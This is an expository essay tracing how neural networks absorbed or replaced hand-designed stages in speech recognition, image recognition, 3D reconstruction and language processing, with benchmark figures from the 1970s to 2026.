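Stockfish's developers could replace one formula with a neural network because the formula did a single, separate job. Early speech and vision systems were chains of parts that each did a job of this kind. Neural networks took over most of these parts between about 2010 and 2020, but not all at once, so it is possible to trace when each part was removed and what its removal required.

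### The stages of a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) divides the classical design into feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. A pronunciation dictionary linked the acoustic model to words.

Feature extraction began by cutting the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, with a new one every 10 milliseconds, as Huang, Baker and Reddy describe in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014). For each window, the program calculated a spectrum, which is the sound's energy at each frequency. A series of these spectra is a spectrogram. Engineers usually grouped the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches, as human hearing is. Until about 2010, most systems then compressed each spectrum into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients,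 about a dozen numbers that describe its overall shape.

The acoustic model estimated how well each window fitted each speech sound. It represented a sound as a hidden Markov model, a short chain of states. Each state had a probability of repeating or moving to the next, so one chain could match both fast and slow speech. Each state also had its own mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), which modelled how likely different features were in that state. Experts wrote the dictionary by hand, listing the sounds in each word. The language model gave the probability of a word given the previous few words, based on counts from a large body of text.

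The search, or decoder, then looked for the word sequence W that maximised P(X|W) × P(W), where X stands for the features. The acoustic model and dictionary supplied P(X|W), and the language model supplied P(W). Suppose the sound fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream", with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002. After the words "a bowl of", the language model might give "ice cream" a probability of 0.1 and "I scream" 0.00001. The product is 0.0002 for "ice cream" and 0.00000003 for "I scream", so the recogniser writes "ice cream".

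### Harpy and the 1970s contest

Sutton's speech example is the research programme that ARPA, now DARPA, ran from 1971 to 1976. It aimed to produce a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the final results. The branching factor is the average number of words that the system's grammar allowed next, so a higher figure means a harder task. Hearsay-II has two entries because its builders tested it with two grammars.

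| System | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9%, 26% | 85 | 33, 46 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |

In Sutton's account, the statistical winners used hidden Markov models and "did much more computation" than their rivals. But Harpy, the only system that clearly met the goals, used the least computation of the four systems and contained a lot of knowledge about words, phonemes and grammar.

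Harpy's builders wrote a grammar of permitted sentences, a graph of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program spent 13 hours compiling all this into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which each path was a permitted sentence written as a series of sounds. To recognise speech, Harpy moved through the recording from start to finish and kept only the paths that scored close to the best one so far. This method, called beam search, typically examined about 3% of the nodes.

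Two earlier systems from the same university, Carnegie Mellon, support Sutton better. Hearsay-I combined separate modules of expert knowledge, while Dragon used a Markov model and searched every path. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks and Hearsay-I 69%, and that Dragon was about 5 to 10 times slower. Here the statistical method was more accurate but used more computation. But Harpy kept Dragon's network and dropped its transition probabilities and most of its search, according to the thesis that introduced it, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976).

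Huang and colleagues, one of whom led the Harpy work, later counted Harpy among the hidden Markov systems. This is defensible because a network without transition probabilities amounts to one in which all permitted next steps are equally likely. Harpy also learned some of its pronunciations and sound templates from recordings. Still, transition probabilities were much of what made Dragon statistical. In the 1970s, Reddy drew nearly the opposite lesson from Sutton's, calling the project one of the few in AI where more knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

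The comparison with Hearsay-II is the fairest, because both systems were run on the same tests. Erman and colleagues think Harpy won partly because searching its compiled network took so little computation that it could keep doubtful paths for longer, and so rarely discarded the right one. This supports the case for search, though the search depended on human knowledge. They also mention that Harpy had better rules for the joins between words, and that its builders had tuned it far more, since each test run took less computation.

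Sutton's account is better supported for the decades that followed. Hidden Markov models with trained probabilities became the standard design in the 1980s, and Huang and colleagues regard statistical learning, and the data and computing that supported it, as the main driver of progress.

### From separate models to one network

The Gaussian mixtures were the first part of the recogniser to be replaced. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes hybrid systems in which a neural network estimates the probability of each hidden Markov state and the rest of the system stays the same. Researchers compare recognisers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. On recorded telephone conversations, a hybrid trained on 309 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.5%, against 27.4%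 for a Gaussian system trained on the same recordings. A Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6%.

The change also made part of the feature extraction unnecessary. Cepstral coefficients suited Gaussian mixtures, which in their usual form poorly model inputs that rise and fall together, as neighbouring frequency bands do. Networks don't have this problem, and Huang and colleagues report that researchers went back to plainer spectra because cepstral coefficients had discarded information that a network could use. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge can get in the way of learning is literally true here.

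The hidden Markov model was harder to remove because it matched each stretch of sound to its part of the text, and people had to invent other ways to do this. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, a network outputs a letter or a blank for every window. A simple rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "cc-aa-t", where "-" is a blank, becomes "cat". Training adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that give the right text, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. An encoder-decoder instead turns the whole recording into an internal representation, then writes the text piece by piece, using the part of the recording relevant to each piece.

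These end-to-end systems were at first less accurate than the pipeline. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, trained an encoder-decoder on 2,000 hours of Google voice searches. Its error rate was 14.1% without a dictionary or separate language model and 10.3% with a language model to re-rank its answers, compared with 8.0% for Google's hybrid system. Two years later, in *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) reached 5.6% on voice search, against 6.7% for the conventional system. They used 12,500 hours of speech but also improved the model's design and training, so the additional data doesn't explain all of the gain.

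An end-to-end network can output phonemes as easily as letters, so it can still use a pronunciation dictionary. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) compared the two outputs within the same kind of network. On English voice search, the network that wrote letters did better than the one that wrote phonemes and looked them up in a hand-made dictionary. It also did better across several dialects of English, where a dictionary would need many alternative pronunciations. This is a fairly clean case of absorption, because the rest of the system stayed the same and worked better without the dictionary.

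The language model's history is less direct. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* notes that a network trained jointly on sound and text learns from transcribed speech, whereas a separate language model can learn from any text, which is far more plentiful. The 2017 Google system therefore still used a separate language model for re-ranking. Many recent recognisers use a large language model as their decoder, so the old component has in a sense returned, but as a general model trained for other purposes.

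OpenAI's Whisper applied the end-to-end approach at a much larger scale. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), it is a Transformer trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with transcripts, many of them imperfect. On clean audiobook recordings, Whisper and an earlier network trained on audiobooks both had an error rate of 2.7%. On a range of other recordings, the earlier network's error rate averaged 29.3% and Whisper's averaged 12.8%. Whisper handled accents, noise and ordinary conversation better because its training data was more varied. Engineers had previously used special adaptation steps for these conditions.

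Whisper still relied on some hand-written rules. Its developers wrote filters to remove transcripts from the training data that looked like the output of other speech recognisers. For long recordings, they added checks on the network's output. For example, if the text compresses too well, it is probably repetitive, so the program tries again with more randomness.

### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

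By March 2026, Whisper was no longer near the top in accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on the same recordings. On short English clips, the best system had an average error rate of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for the third version of Whisper's large model. Six of the ten leading systems used a large language model as the decoder.

Most of the leading open systems process sound with a Conformer, a network that combines convolution with the Transformer's attention, which can relate any two moments in a recording. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Conformer*. They removed its distinctive parts one at a time and found that the convolution mattered most. Their models were small by current standards, and we can't tell from the leaderboard whether convolution still matters, because the entries also differ in data and training.

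General models are now good at transcription too. In a separate benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 2.9%, although Google had not trained it specifically to transcribe, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. ElevenLabs' specialised Scribe v2 had an error rate of 2.3%, and Whisper 4.2%. Another specialised system, StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR, led the firm's ranking in September 2026 with an error rate of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). A general model has therefore absorbed nearly the whole pipeline, but the best specialised systems are still somewhat more accurate.

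The spectrogram is the main stage that people still design by hand. Whisper takes 80 mel bands as input and passes them through two convolutional layers (*A comparative analysis between Conformer-Transducer, Whisper, and wav2vec2*, 2023). This step isn't strictly necessary. Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* cites wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 network that learns its own features from the raw sound wave. The best system with an encoder from this family ranks only 53rd on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but it also covers more than 1,600 languages, so its rank is weak evidence about the choice of input. Convenience is probably a large part of why people still use spectrograms. A spectrogram reduces 16,000 measurements per second to 100 short lists of numbers and discards little that a listener would miss.

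Developers also choose decoders by hand to suit the use. Srivastav and colleagues find that the most accurate system transcribes 525 seconds of audio per second of computing. NVIDIA's Parakeet, which has a simpler decoder that can skip over stretches of sound, transcribes 3,390 seconds with an error rate of 6.05%. Customers can also still supply word lists. Microsoft's December announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), reports an average error rate of 4.5% across 64 languages. The system lets users add up to 10,000 keywords, such as medicines and product names. These lists serve part of the old dictionary's purpose by covering words too rare or too new for the model to learn from its training data.

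An average error rate can hide errors in important details. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) tested Whisper and a version of Parakeet on workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details. Both got about 10% of words wrong, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the important values, while Parakeet preserved 78.81%.

### SIFT, HOG and AlexNet

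Image recognition before 2012 also began with hand-designed features. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, which can all change when the light changes or the camera moves, so designers wanted features that would stay much the same.

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find pedestrians, describe an image by the directions of its edges. For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the pixel on the left from that of the pixel on the right, and the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. If the differences are 40 and 30, the brightness changes with a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 at an angle of about 37 degrees. The program then divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and adds up the strengths in each cell in a histogram with nine ranges of direction. This pixel adds 50 to its cell's histogram.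 Finally, the program rescales the histograms in overlapping blocks of four cells, which reduces the effect of differences in lighting. A window of 64 by 128 pixels becomes 3,780 numbers.

A linear classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and detects a person if the total is high enough. The system learns only these weights from training data. Dalal and Triggs chose the earlier steps through experiments. For example, they found that blurring the image first, a common practice at the time, cut the share of pedestrians detected from 89% to 80% at the same rate of false alarms.

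SIFT, which David Lowe developed from 1999, describes small patches instead of a whole window. It picks out distinctive points, such as corners and blobs, at several scales, and rotates each patch to its dominant edge direction so that a tilted camera makes little difference. It then divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and computes a histogram of eight edge directions in each cell, giving a descriptor of 128 numbers for each point. To classify a photograph, programs summarised its hundreds or thousands of descriptors, for instance by counting how many fell into each of a set of typical kinds, and passed the summary to a classifier.

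The ImageNet competition tested such systems on 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images. A system made an error on an image if none of its five guesses was right. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, the best system with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, while a convolutional network now known as AlexNet had 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training images. The gains from hand-designed features had levelled off, as Sutton's argument predicts, although three years is a short period to judge from.

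AlexNet was the same kind of network as LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits in the 1990s. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) compares the two and attributes AlexNet's breakthrough to graphics processors and the size and quality of ImageNet. AlexNet had only one more layer than LeNet-5, eight to seven, but it had about 60 million weights to LeNet-5's 60,000. AlexNet also used a simpler unit that sped up training severalfold, and a technique called dropout, which randomly switches units off to keep the network from just memorising its examples.

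AlexNet learned features similar to those that designers had built by hand. Many of the edge detectors in its first layer picked out particular angles, much as a HOG histogram does, and its later layers combined them in ways nobody had known how to program. Some human knowledge also moved into the training data. AlexNet's builders, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, trained it on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each photograph, which trained it to recognise an object despite such changes.

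### Convolution against the Vision Transformer

Convolution was the assumption that Sutton's essay did not reject. A unit connected to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 weights. Each of AlexNet's first-layer detectors covers 11 by 11 pixels and reuses the same 363 weights across the image. The small detectors also rely on nearby pixels being related. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the QR code as an exception, because knowing the colour of one square reveals little about its neighbours.

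Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of convolution's assumptions in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers and processes the lists with a Transformer, which others had developed for translation. Any patch can attend to any other from the first layer on. The network has to learn which patches are neighbours, because its design doesn't specify this.

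When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on Google's private collection of about 300 million images, it was more accurate. Its largest version then classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly on the first guess, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network. After training, patches close together in the image had similar position codes, so the network had learned how the patches were arranged. Nottingham concludes that models can acquire such assumptions about image structure through scale.

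The same experiments included hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a Transformer. The hybrids did slightly better than plain Transformers at small compute budgets, but the advantage disappeared for larger models, so the convolutional network counts as absorbed under the removal test.

The Vision Transformer's lower training compute doesn't show that convolution holds a large network back. One Vision Transformer matched the large convolutional network with about a fifteenth of the training compute, but the two came from different projects with different training settings. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds under similar conditions, the Vision Transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute to match the convolutional networks, which followed a design from 2015.

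In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a newer convolutional design on about 4 billion images, using a compute budget comparable to those of Vision Transformers. Its error on unseen images fell smoothly with compute, as a scaling law would predict. The best version reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after 110,000 core-hours on Google AI chips. Smith and colleagues estimate that Vision Transformers would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same hardware to reach 90.2% and 280,000 to reach 90.45%.

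As the comparisons became fairer, the advantage of removing convolution fell from fifteenfold to nothing. The comparison is still uncertain, because ImageNet scores near 90% leave little room for differences to show, and the Transformers' results came from other teams with somewhat different data. But there is no sign that convolution limits performance at these budgets. A network can learn what convolution provides, but building it in does no measurable harm, so the choice can depend on other things, such as whether the same network must also read text.

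Vision Transformers trained on small image collections still benefit from knowledge that their designers left out of the network. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, supplied this knowledge through training. They raised the accuracy of a Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet from 77.9% to 81.8%, mostly by altering the training images more heavily, and to 83.4% by also having it learn from a convolutional network's answers. Walton and collaborators instead put a small convolutional stage back at the Transformer's input. One of these approaches is likely to remain worthwhile in fields such as medical imaging, where, as *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* notes, scans and expert labels are scarce and expensive.

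### Reconstructing a scene from photographs

Sutton lists SIFT among the methods that vision researchers have discarded, which is true for object recognition. However, researchers kept using it to work out the shape of a scene and the positions of the cameras from a set of ordinary photographs.

The classical method finds SIFT points in every photograph and matches those with similar descriptors. It uses the matches to calculate how the cameras were positioned and oriented relative to each other, and discards matches that don't fit. It then places each point in space where the lines of sight from two cameras cross. Small errors accumulate, so a final step called bundle adjustment corrects all cameras and points together. This step minimises the sum of ‖x_ij − π(C_i, X_j)‖² over all observations, where x_ij is where point j appears in photograph i, and π(C_i, X_j) is where it should appear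 given the estimated camera C_i and position X_j. The function π is the ordinary geometry of a camera, which was known long before computers existed.

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced nearly all of this with one network, a Transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. In a single pass, it takes up to hundreds of photographs and outputs the camera parameters, the distance to each pixel and the paths of points between images. The table gives the paper's results for sets of ten photographs. The score combines errors in the cameras' relative rotation and direction up to 30 degrees, and a perfect score is 100.

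| Method | RealEstate10K (houses) | CO3Dv2 (objects) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP, classical, with learned point matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | about 15 s |
| VGGSfM v2, a trained version of the pipeline | 78.9 | 83.4 | about 10 s |
| VGGT | 85.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 s |
| VGGT with bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | about 1.8 s |

Ten photographs with little overlap are hard for COLMAP, the standard classical program, which does much better with many overlapping views. Even so, the network alone beat every earlier method in the comparison, though it had not been trained on the house videos.

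Bundle adjustment still adds 8.2 points on the houses and 3.6 on the objects. It helps more under stricter scoring. On photographs of tourist landmarks, with errors counted only up to 3 degrees, it raised VGGT's score from 39.2 to 66.4. The network also reduces the computation bundle adjustment needs, because its starting point leaves little to correct. Bundle adjustment is therefore a retained component, at least for users who need exact positions and can wait a second or two.

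Geometry also improved the accuracy of VGGT's own output. The network can predict the 3D position of each pixel directly, or a textbook formula can calculate it from the network's predicted distance and camera parameters. The calculated positions were more accurate, with an average error of 0.677 against 0.709 on a standard test.

*Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* relays vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann's prediction that explicit camera positions "will go, too", as systems learn to act on or generate images without first reconstructing a scene. That may happen for tasks where nobody needs the positions, but surveyors do. VGGT's developers needed them too, because part of their training data consisted of scenes that COLMAP had already reconstructed using steps that included bundle adjustment.

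## Language: grammars, translation pipelines and knowledge bases

Programs for written language also began as chains of separate parts, many of which linguists designed. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition research from the 1970s, famously said that the recogniser improved "every time I fire a linguist", in the wording that ICLR Blogposts reproduces. The same IBM group later applied its statistical methods to translation, where counts from translated texts replaced the linguists' rules. A single neural network then replaced the whole chain.

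### From words to meaning

A classical language program analysed a sentence such as "I have read the book" in stages. It first split the text into words, which is easy here but harder in Chinese, which is written without spaces. A tagger then labelled each word with its part of speech, marking "book" as a noun here, although it is a verb in "book a table". A parser found the grammatical structure, in which "the book" is the object of "read". The last stage turned this structure into a meaning representation that other programs could use, such as read(speaker, book) with a mark for past time.

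Each stage depended on the one before. If four stages each handle 95% of sentences correctly and their errors are independent, only about 81% of sentences (0.95^4) come through without an error. Later stages could rarely correct a tagger's mistake, even when the meaning of the sentence made it obvious.

Linguists first wrote grammars by hand, but from the early 1990s they increasingly annotated texts instead. The Penn Treebank marks the grammatical structure of each sentence in about a million words of newspaper text, and parsers trained on it soon did better than those with hand-written grammars. Linguists were still needed at this point because their annotations supplied the knowledge used to train the parsers.

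### A phrase-based translation system

Phrase-based translation, the leading method from about 2003 to 2015, skipped most of this analysis. For example, such a system might have to translate the German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen", literally "I have the book read".

The system learned from millions of sentences with human translations, such as those in the proceedings of the European Parliament. It first estimated which words correspond, a step called alignment. If "Buch" and "book" often appear in the same sentence pairs while the other words change, they probably match. When "das Buch" is translated as "the book", "the" is then the more likely match for "das". The program repeated this calculation over the whole collection until the estimates stopped changing much.

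It then collected matching sequences of words in a phrase table, with a probability for each translation. For example, the table might list "I have" for "ich habe" with a probability of 0.5, "the book" for "das Buch" with 0.8, and "read" for "gelesen" with 0.4. The product of these probabilities is 0.16, regardless of the order of the English phrases.

In phrase-based translation, a phrase is any run of words. In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003), Koehn, Och and Marcu tried keeping only phrases that a parser recognised as grammatical units, and the translations got worse. This removed useful pairs such as "there is" for "es gibt", which don't form a unit in either language.

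Two more parts of the system determined the word order. The reordering model penalised jumps in the German sentence. To produce natural English, the system must skip two words to reach "gelesen" and then go back three places for "das Buch". If each of these five places halves the score, the score is multiplied by 0.5^5, or about 0.031. The language model, the same kind used in classical speech recognisers, favoured the natural order. The numbers below are invented.

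| | I have the book read | I have read the book |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Reordering | 1 | 0.031 |
| Language model | 10^-9 | 10^-6 |
| Product | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-9 |

The correct sentence wins by about 31 to 1, but only if the factors have sensible weights. The system weighted each factor by raising it to a power. If the power on the reordering factor were 3 instead of 1, the wrong sentence would win by about 33 to 1. A tuning program tried different powers on a few thousand sentences and kept the powers that gave the highest BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the output shares with a human translation.

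### Neural translation

In 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le showed in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* that one trained network could do all of this. Like the later speech recognisers, it was an encoder-decoder, and it represented the source sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers. It reached a BLEU score of 34.8 on English-to-French translation, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Long sentences were hard to represent in a fixed-length list, so Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, also in 2014, let the network draw on different source words as it wrote each new one. This mechanism, called attention, learned to do roughly the job of alignment. Google adopted neural translation in 2016, and in human evaluations on simple sentences the new system made about 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one.

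Phrase-based translation did better than neural translation when data was scarce. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on increasing amounts of English and Spanish text. With 0.4 million words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6. The neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7 with 24 million words, and by 31.1 to 28.4 with all 386 million. In 2019, Sennrich and Zhang found that careful tuning let neural systems overtake phrase-based ones with far less data, so part of the early gap came from poor settings.

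Phrase-based and neural translation systems both learned from data, so less hand-written grammar does not explain the neural system's advantage. The phrase-based design fixed what each component did, and each component processed only a few words at a time. Overcoming these limits required a new method, so the phrase-based system counts as replaced rather than absorbed.

### General language models overtake dedicated ones

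WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest in which people score translations of new texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) judged that the era of large language models had arrived, though translation was not yet solved. A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that all but one of the outside entries used such a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model not specially prepared for the contest, finished in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. Professional human translations finished in the top group for 6 of the 15 pairs that had them.

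The table shows average human scores out of 100 for translations from English. The column for small specialised models gives the best score among three models with 7 to 14 billion weights (Algharb, Wenyiil and Shy-hunyuan-MT). The online service is a commercial translation provider whose name the organisers withhold. A dash means nobody scored that system for that language.

| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best small specialised model | Online service |
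|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.4 | – |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 | – |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 67.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |

Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, concludes that dedicated engines scored below large language models on every task. This is slightly overstated, because a dedicated online service beat Anthropic's Claude 4 in Estonian and Icelandic. Specialisation also still helps in some languages. Algharb won the Chinese contest outright, but its developers built it by training a general language model, Qwen 3, further on translation, without writing any translation rules into it.

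The gap between the best general models and small dedicated translation models widened in the 2026 contest. *In the Blind* (2026) reanalyses the contest's human scores for 16 language pairs. The six strongest automatic systems included unmodified versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The paper compares these six with a set of translations whose developers had picked the best output from several models. The translations taken from general models were about as good as those of the top six, while those taken from an open translation model scored 14 to 17 points lower than the top six on the same passages. The dedicated models were also much smaller and translated in a single pass, without the worked examples given to the general models, so the gap reflects more than specialisation. Human translation from scratch still ranked first overall, though only six pairs had human translations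 to compare.

The developers had picked the weaker outputs because those outputs scored higher on an automatic quality measure. The same problem had appeared in 2025, when Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Egyptian Arabic on automatic measures but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had trained it partly to score well on such measures. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the company Cohere, finds that the older measures no longer agree well with human judges and uses a general language model as the judge instead.

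Some entries used a general model in a multi-step workflow. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models write a series of revised translations and then vote between pairs of them. Among the top systems, such workflows gained little over a single model. On passages where the assembled set used a general model, the multi-step systems TRIVE and Wayfinder scored 1.7 and 1.9 points above the set, while Gemini alone scored 1.4 above it.

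The old problem of compounding errors persists in speech translation. In 2025, entrants could start from a video or from a Whisper transcript of it. Kocmi and colleagues found speech the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because of errors in those transcripts.

### Looking for the old stages inside a network

A translation model has no separate tagger or parser, but it may have learned to perform the same tasks. To find out, researchers run sentences through the trained network, record the numbers that each layer produces for each word, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict, say, the part of speech from those numbers. They leave the network unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the numbers contain that information in a form the probe can use.

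Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT, a Transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words. They found the stages of the classical pipeline in their usual order. Parts of speech were most readable in the earlier layers, followed by grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Unlike a pipeline, BERT could also revise the results of earlier stages. In a sentence about a player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, BERT first represented Toronto as a place, in its middle layers, and later as a team.

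Hewitt and Manning, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), looked for whole parse trees in a network's word vectors. In the tree for "I have read the book", "the" is one step from "book" and two from "read". If h_i and h_j are the vectors for two words, the probe learns one matrix B, the same for all sentences, that makes ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² as close as possible to the number of steps between them. Linking the closest words then gives a predicted tree. With the largest BERT model, 82.5% of the links were right, compared with 48.9% from linking each word to the next and 59.8% from a network with random weights in its upper layers.

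A probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this in 2019 by giving each word an arbitrary label. Flexible probes learned many of these labels too, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model encodes the property being tested. The apparent order of the stages also depends on the test examples, because some tasks need more of the sentence than others. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) obtained 196 different orderings of seven tasks by changing how much context the examples required.

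A network may not use all the information that a probe can detect in it. For example, the vector representing a word might reveal its part of speech only because it identifies the word. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed one kind of information at a time from BERT's representations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing part-of-speech information made the predictions much worse, while removing phrase boundaries made almost no difference, although a probe could detect both. How easily a probe detected information did not predict how much BERT depended on it.

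Direct interventions give better evidence. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that two language models each use the same internal features for grammatical number, gender and tense across many languages. They could predictably alter the grammar of a translation by changing these features. General models have therefore absorbed at least part of the grammarian's job, but the evidence doesn't show that they do it in separate stages.

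### Expert systems and Cyc

Other programs contained hand-written knowledge of the world. An expert system had a list of if-then rules and an inference engine that chained them. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 test on meningitis cases, outside specialists accepted 65% of its recommendations and 42.5% to 62.5% of those from five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, but businesses adopted similar systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed.

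Expert systems needed a narrow field, experts who could put what they knew into words, and staff to keep the rules up to date. By 1987 XCON had over 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as products changed. Expert systems also had no fallback for cases outside their rules.

Douglas Lenat thought AI systems needed common sense, and in 1984 he began writing it down in a project called Cyc. Its staff used a formal language based on logic to enter statements such as "people cannot be in two places at once." Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, but it never reached that point. After about 2,000 person-years of work, it held tens of millions of statements, and people were still entering more.

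Finding the relevant statements was a second difficulty, because the possible chains of reasoning multiply with each step, as positions do in a chess program's search tree. Cyc's developers added over a thousand specialised reasoning modules to keep the search manageable. More compute would have helped with the search, but the knowledge grew only as fast as people could type it in, and their time does not get cheaper the way computation does.

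Language models took over much of what Cyc was built to do. Its staff had wanted a program that could tell what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019, a language model with some extra training got about 90% of a standard set of such puzzles right. Cyc still offers a derivation of each conclusion, which lists the statements behind it. Lenat and Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that language models lack such derivations and would be more trustworthy with them.

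### Why systems still look facts up

Language models also absorbed some of the work of databases. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, which nobody had trained to store facts, by having it fill the gap in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___." On one large set of facts, BERT's first guess was right 32.3% of the time, about as often as a conventional system that extracted facts from text (33.8%).

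How well a model learns a fact this way depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. A model with 176 billion weights answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. They estimated that such a model would need about 10^18 weights to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. That figure is out of date because newer models know far more for their size, but rare facts are still the hardest to learn. Generating more training text doesn't solve this. According to ICLR Blogposts, artificial examples can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer but cannot supply new facts.

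A language model can be much smaller if it can consult documents. DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, looked up similar passages in a large text collection as it predicted each new piece of text. With 7.5 billion weights, it performed comparably to models about 25 times larger on a standard collection of texts, mostly because it didn't have to store as much in its weights.

Outside sources can also supply facts that were never in a larger model's training text, such as yesterday's share price or a company's private records. An editor can correct a wrong database entry in seconds, while the same correction inside a network is hard to make and to check. Outside sources also let a reader trace an answer to the document it came from. In these cases, the facts have moved to a tool, and the database is a retained component.

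### The tokeniser

Most language models still use a separate program for the first stage of the old pipeline, splitting text. This program, the tokeniser, cuts text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and gives each a number. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch brought to translation in 2015. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. In a text full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", it might join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", after which "low" is one token. The pieces come from counts, but people chose the procedure and the number of pieces, and the model can't change any of this during training.

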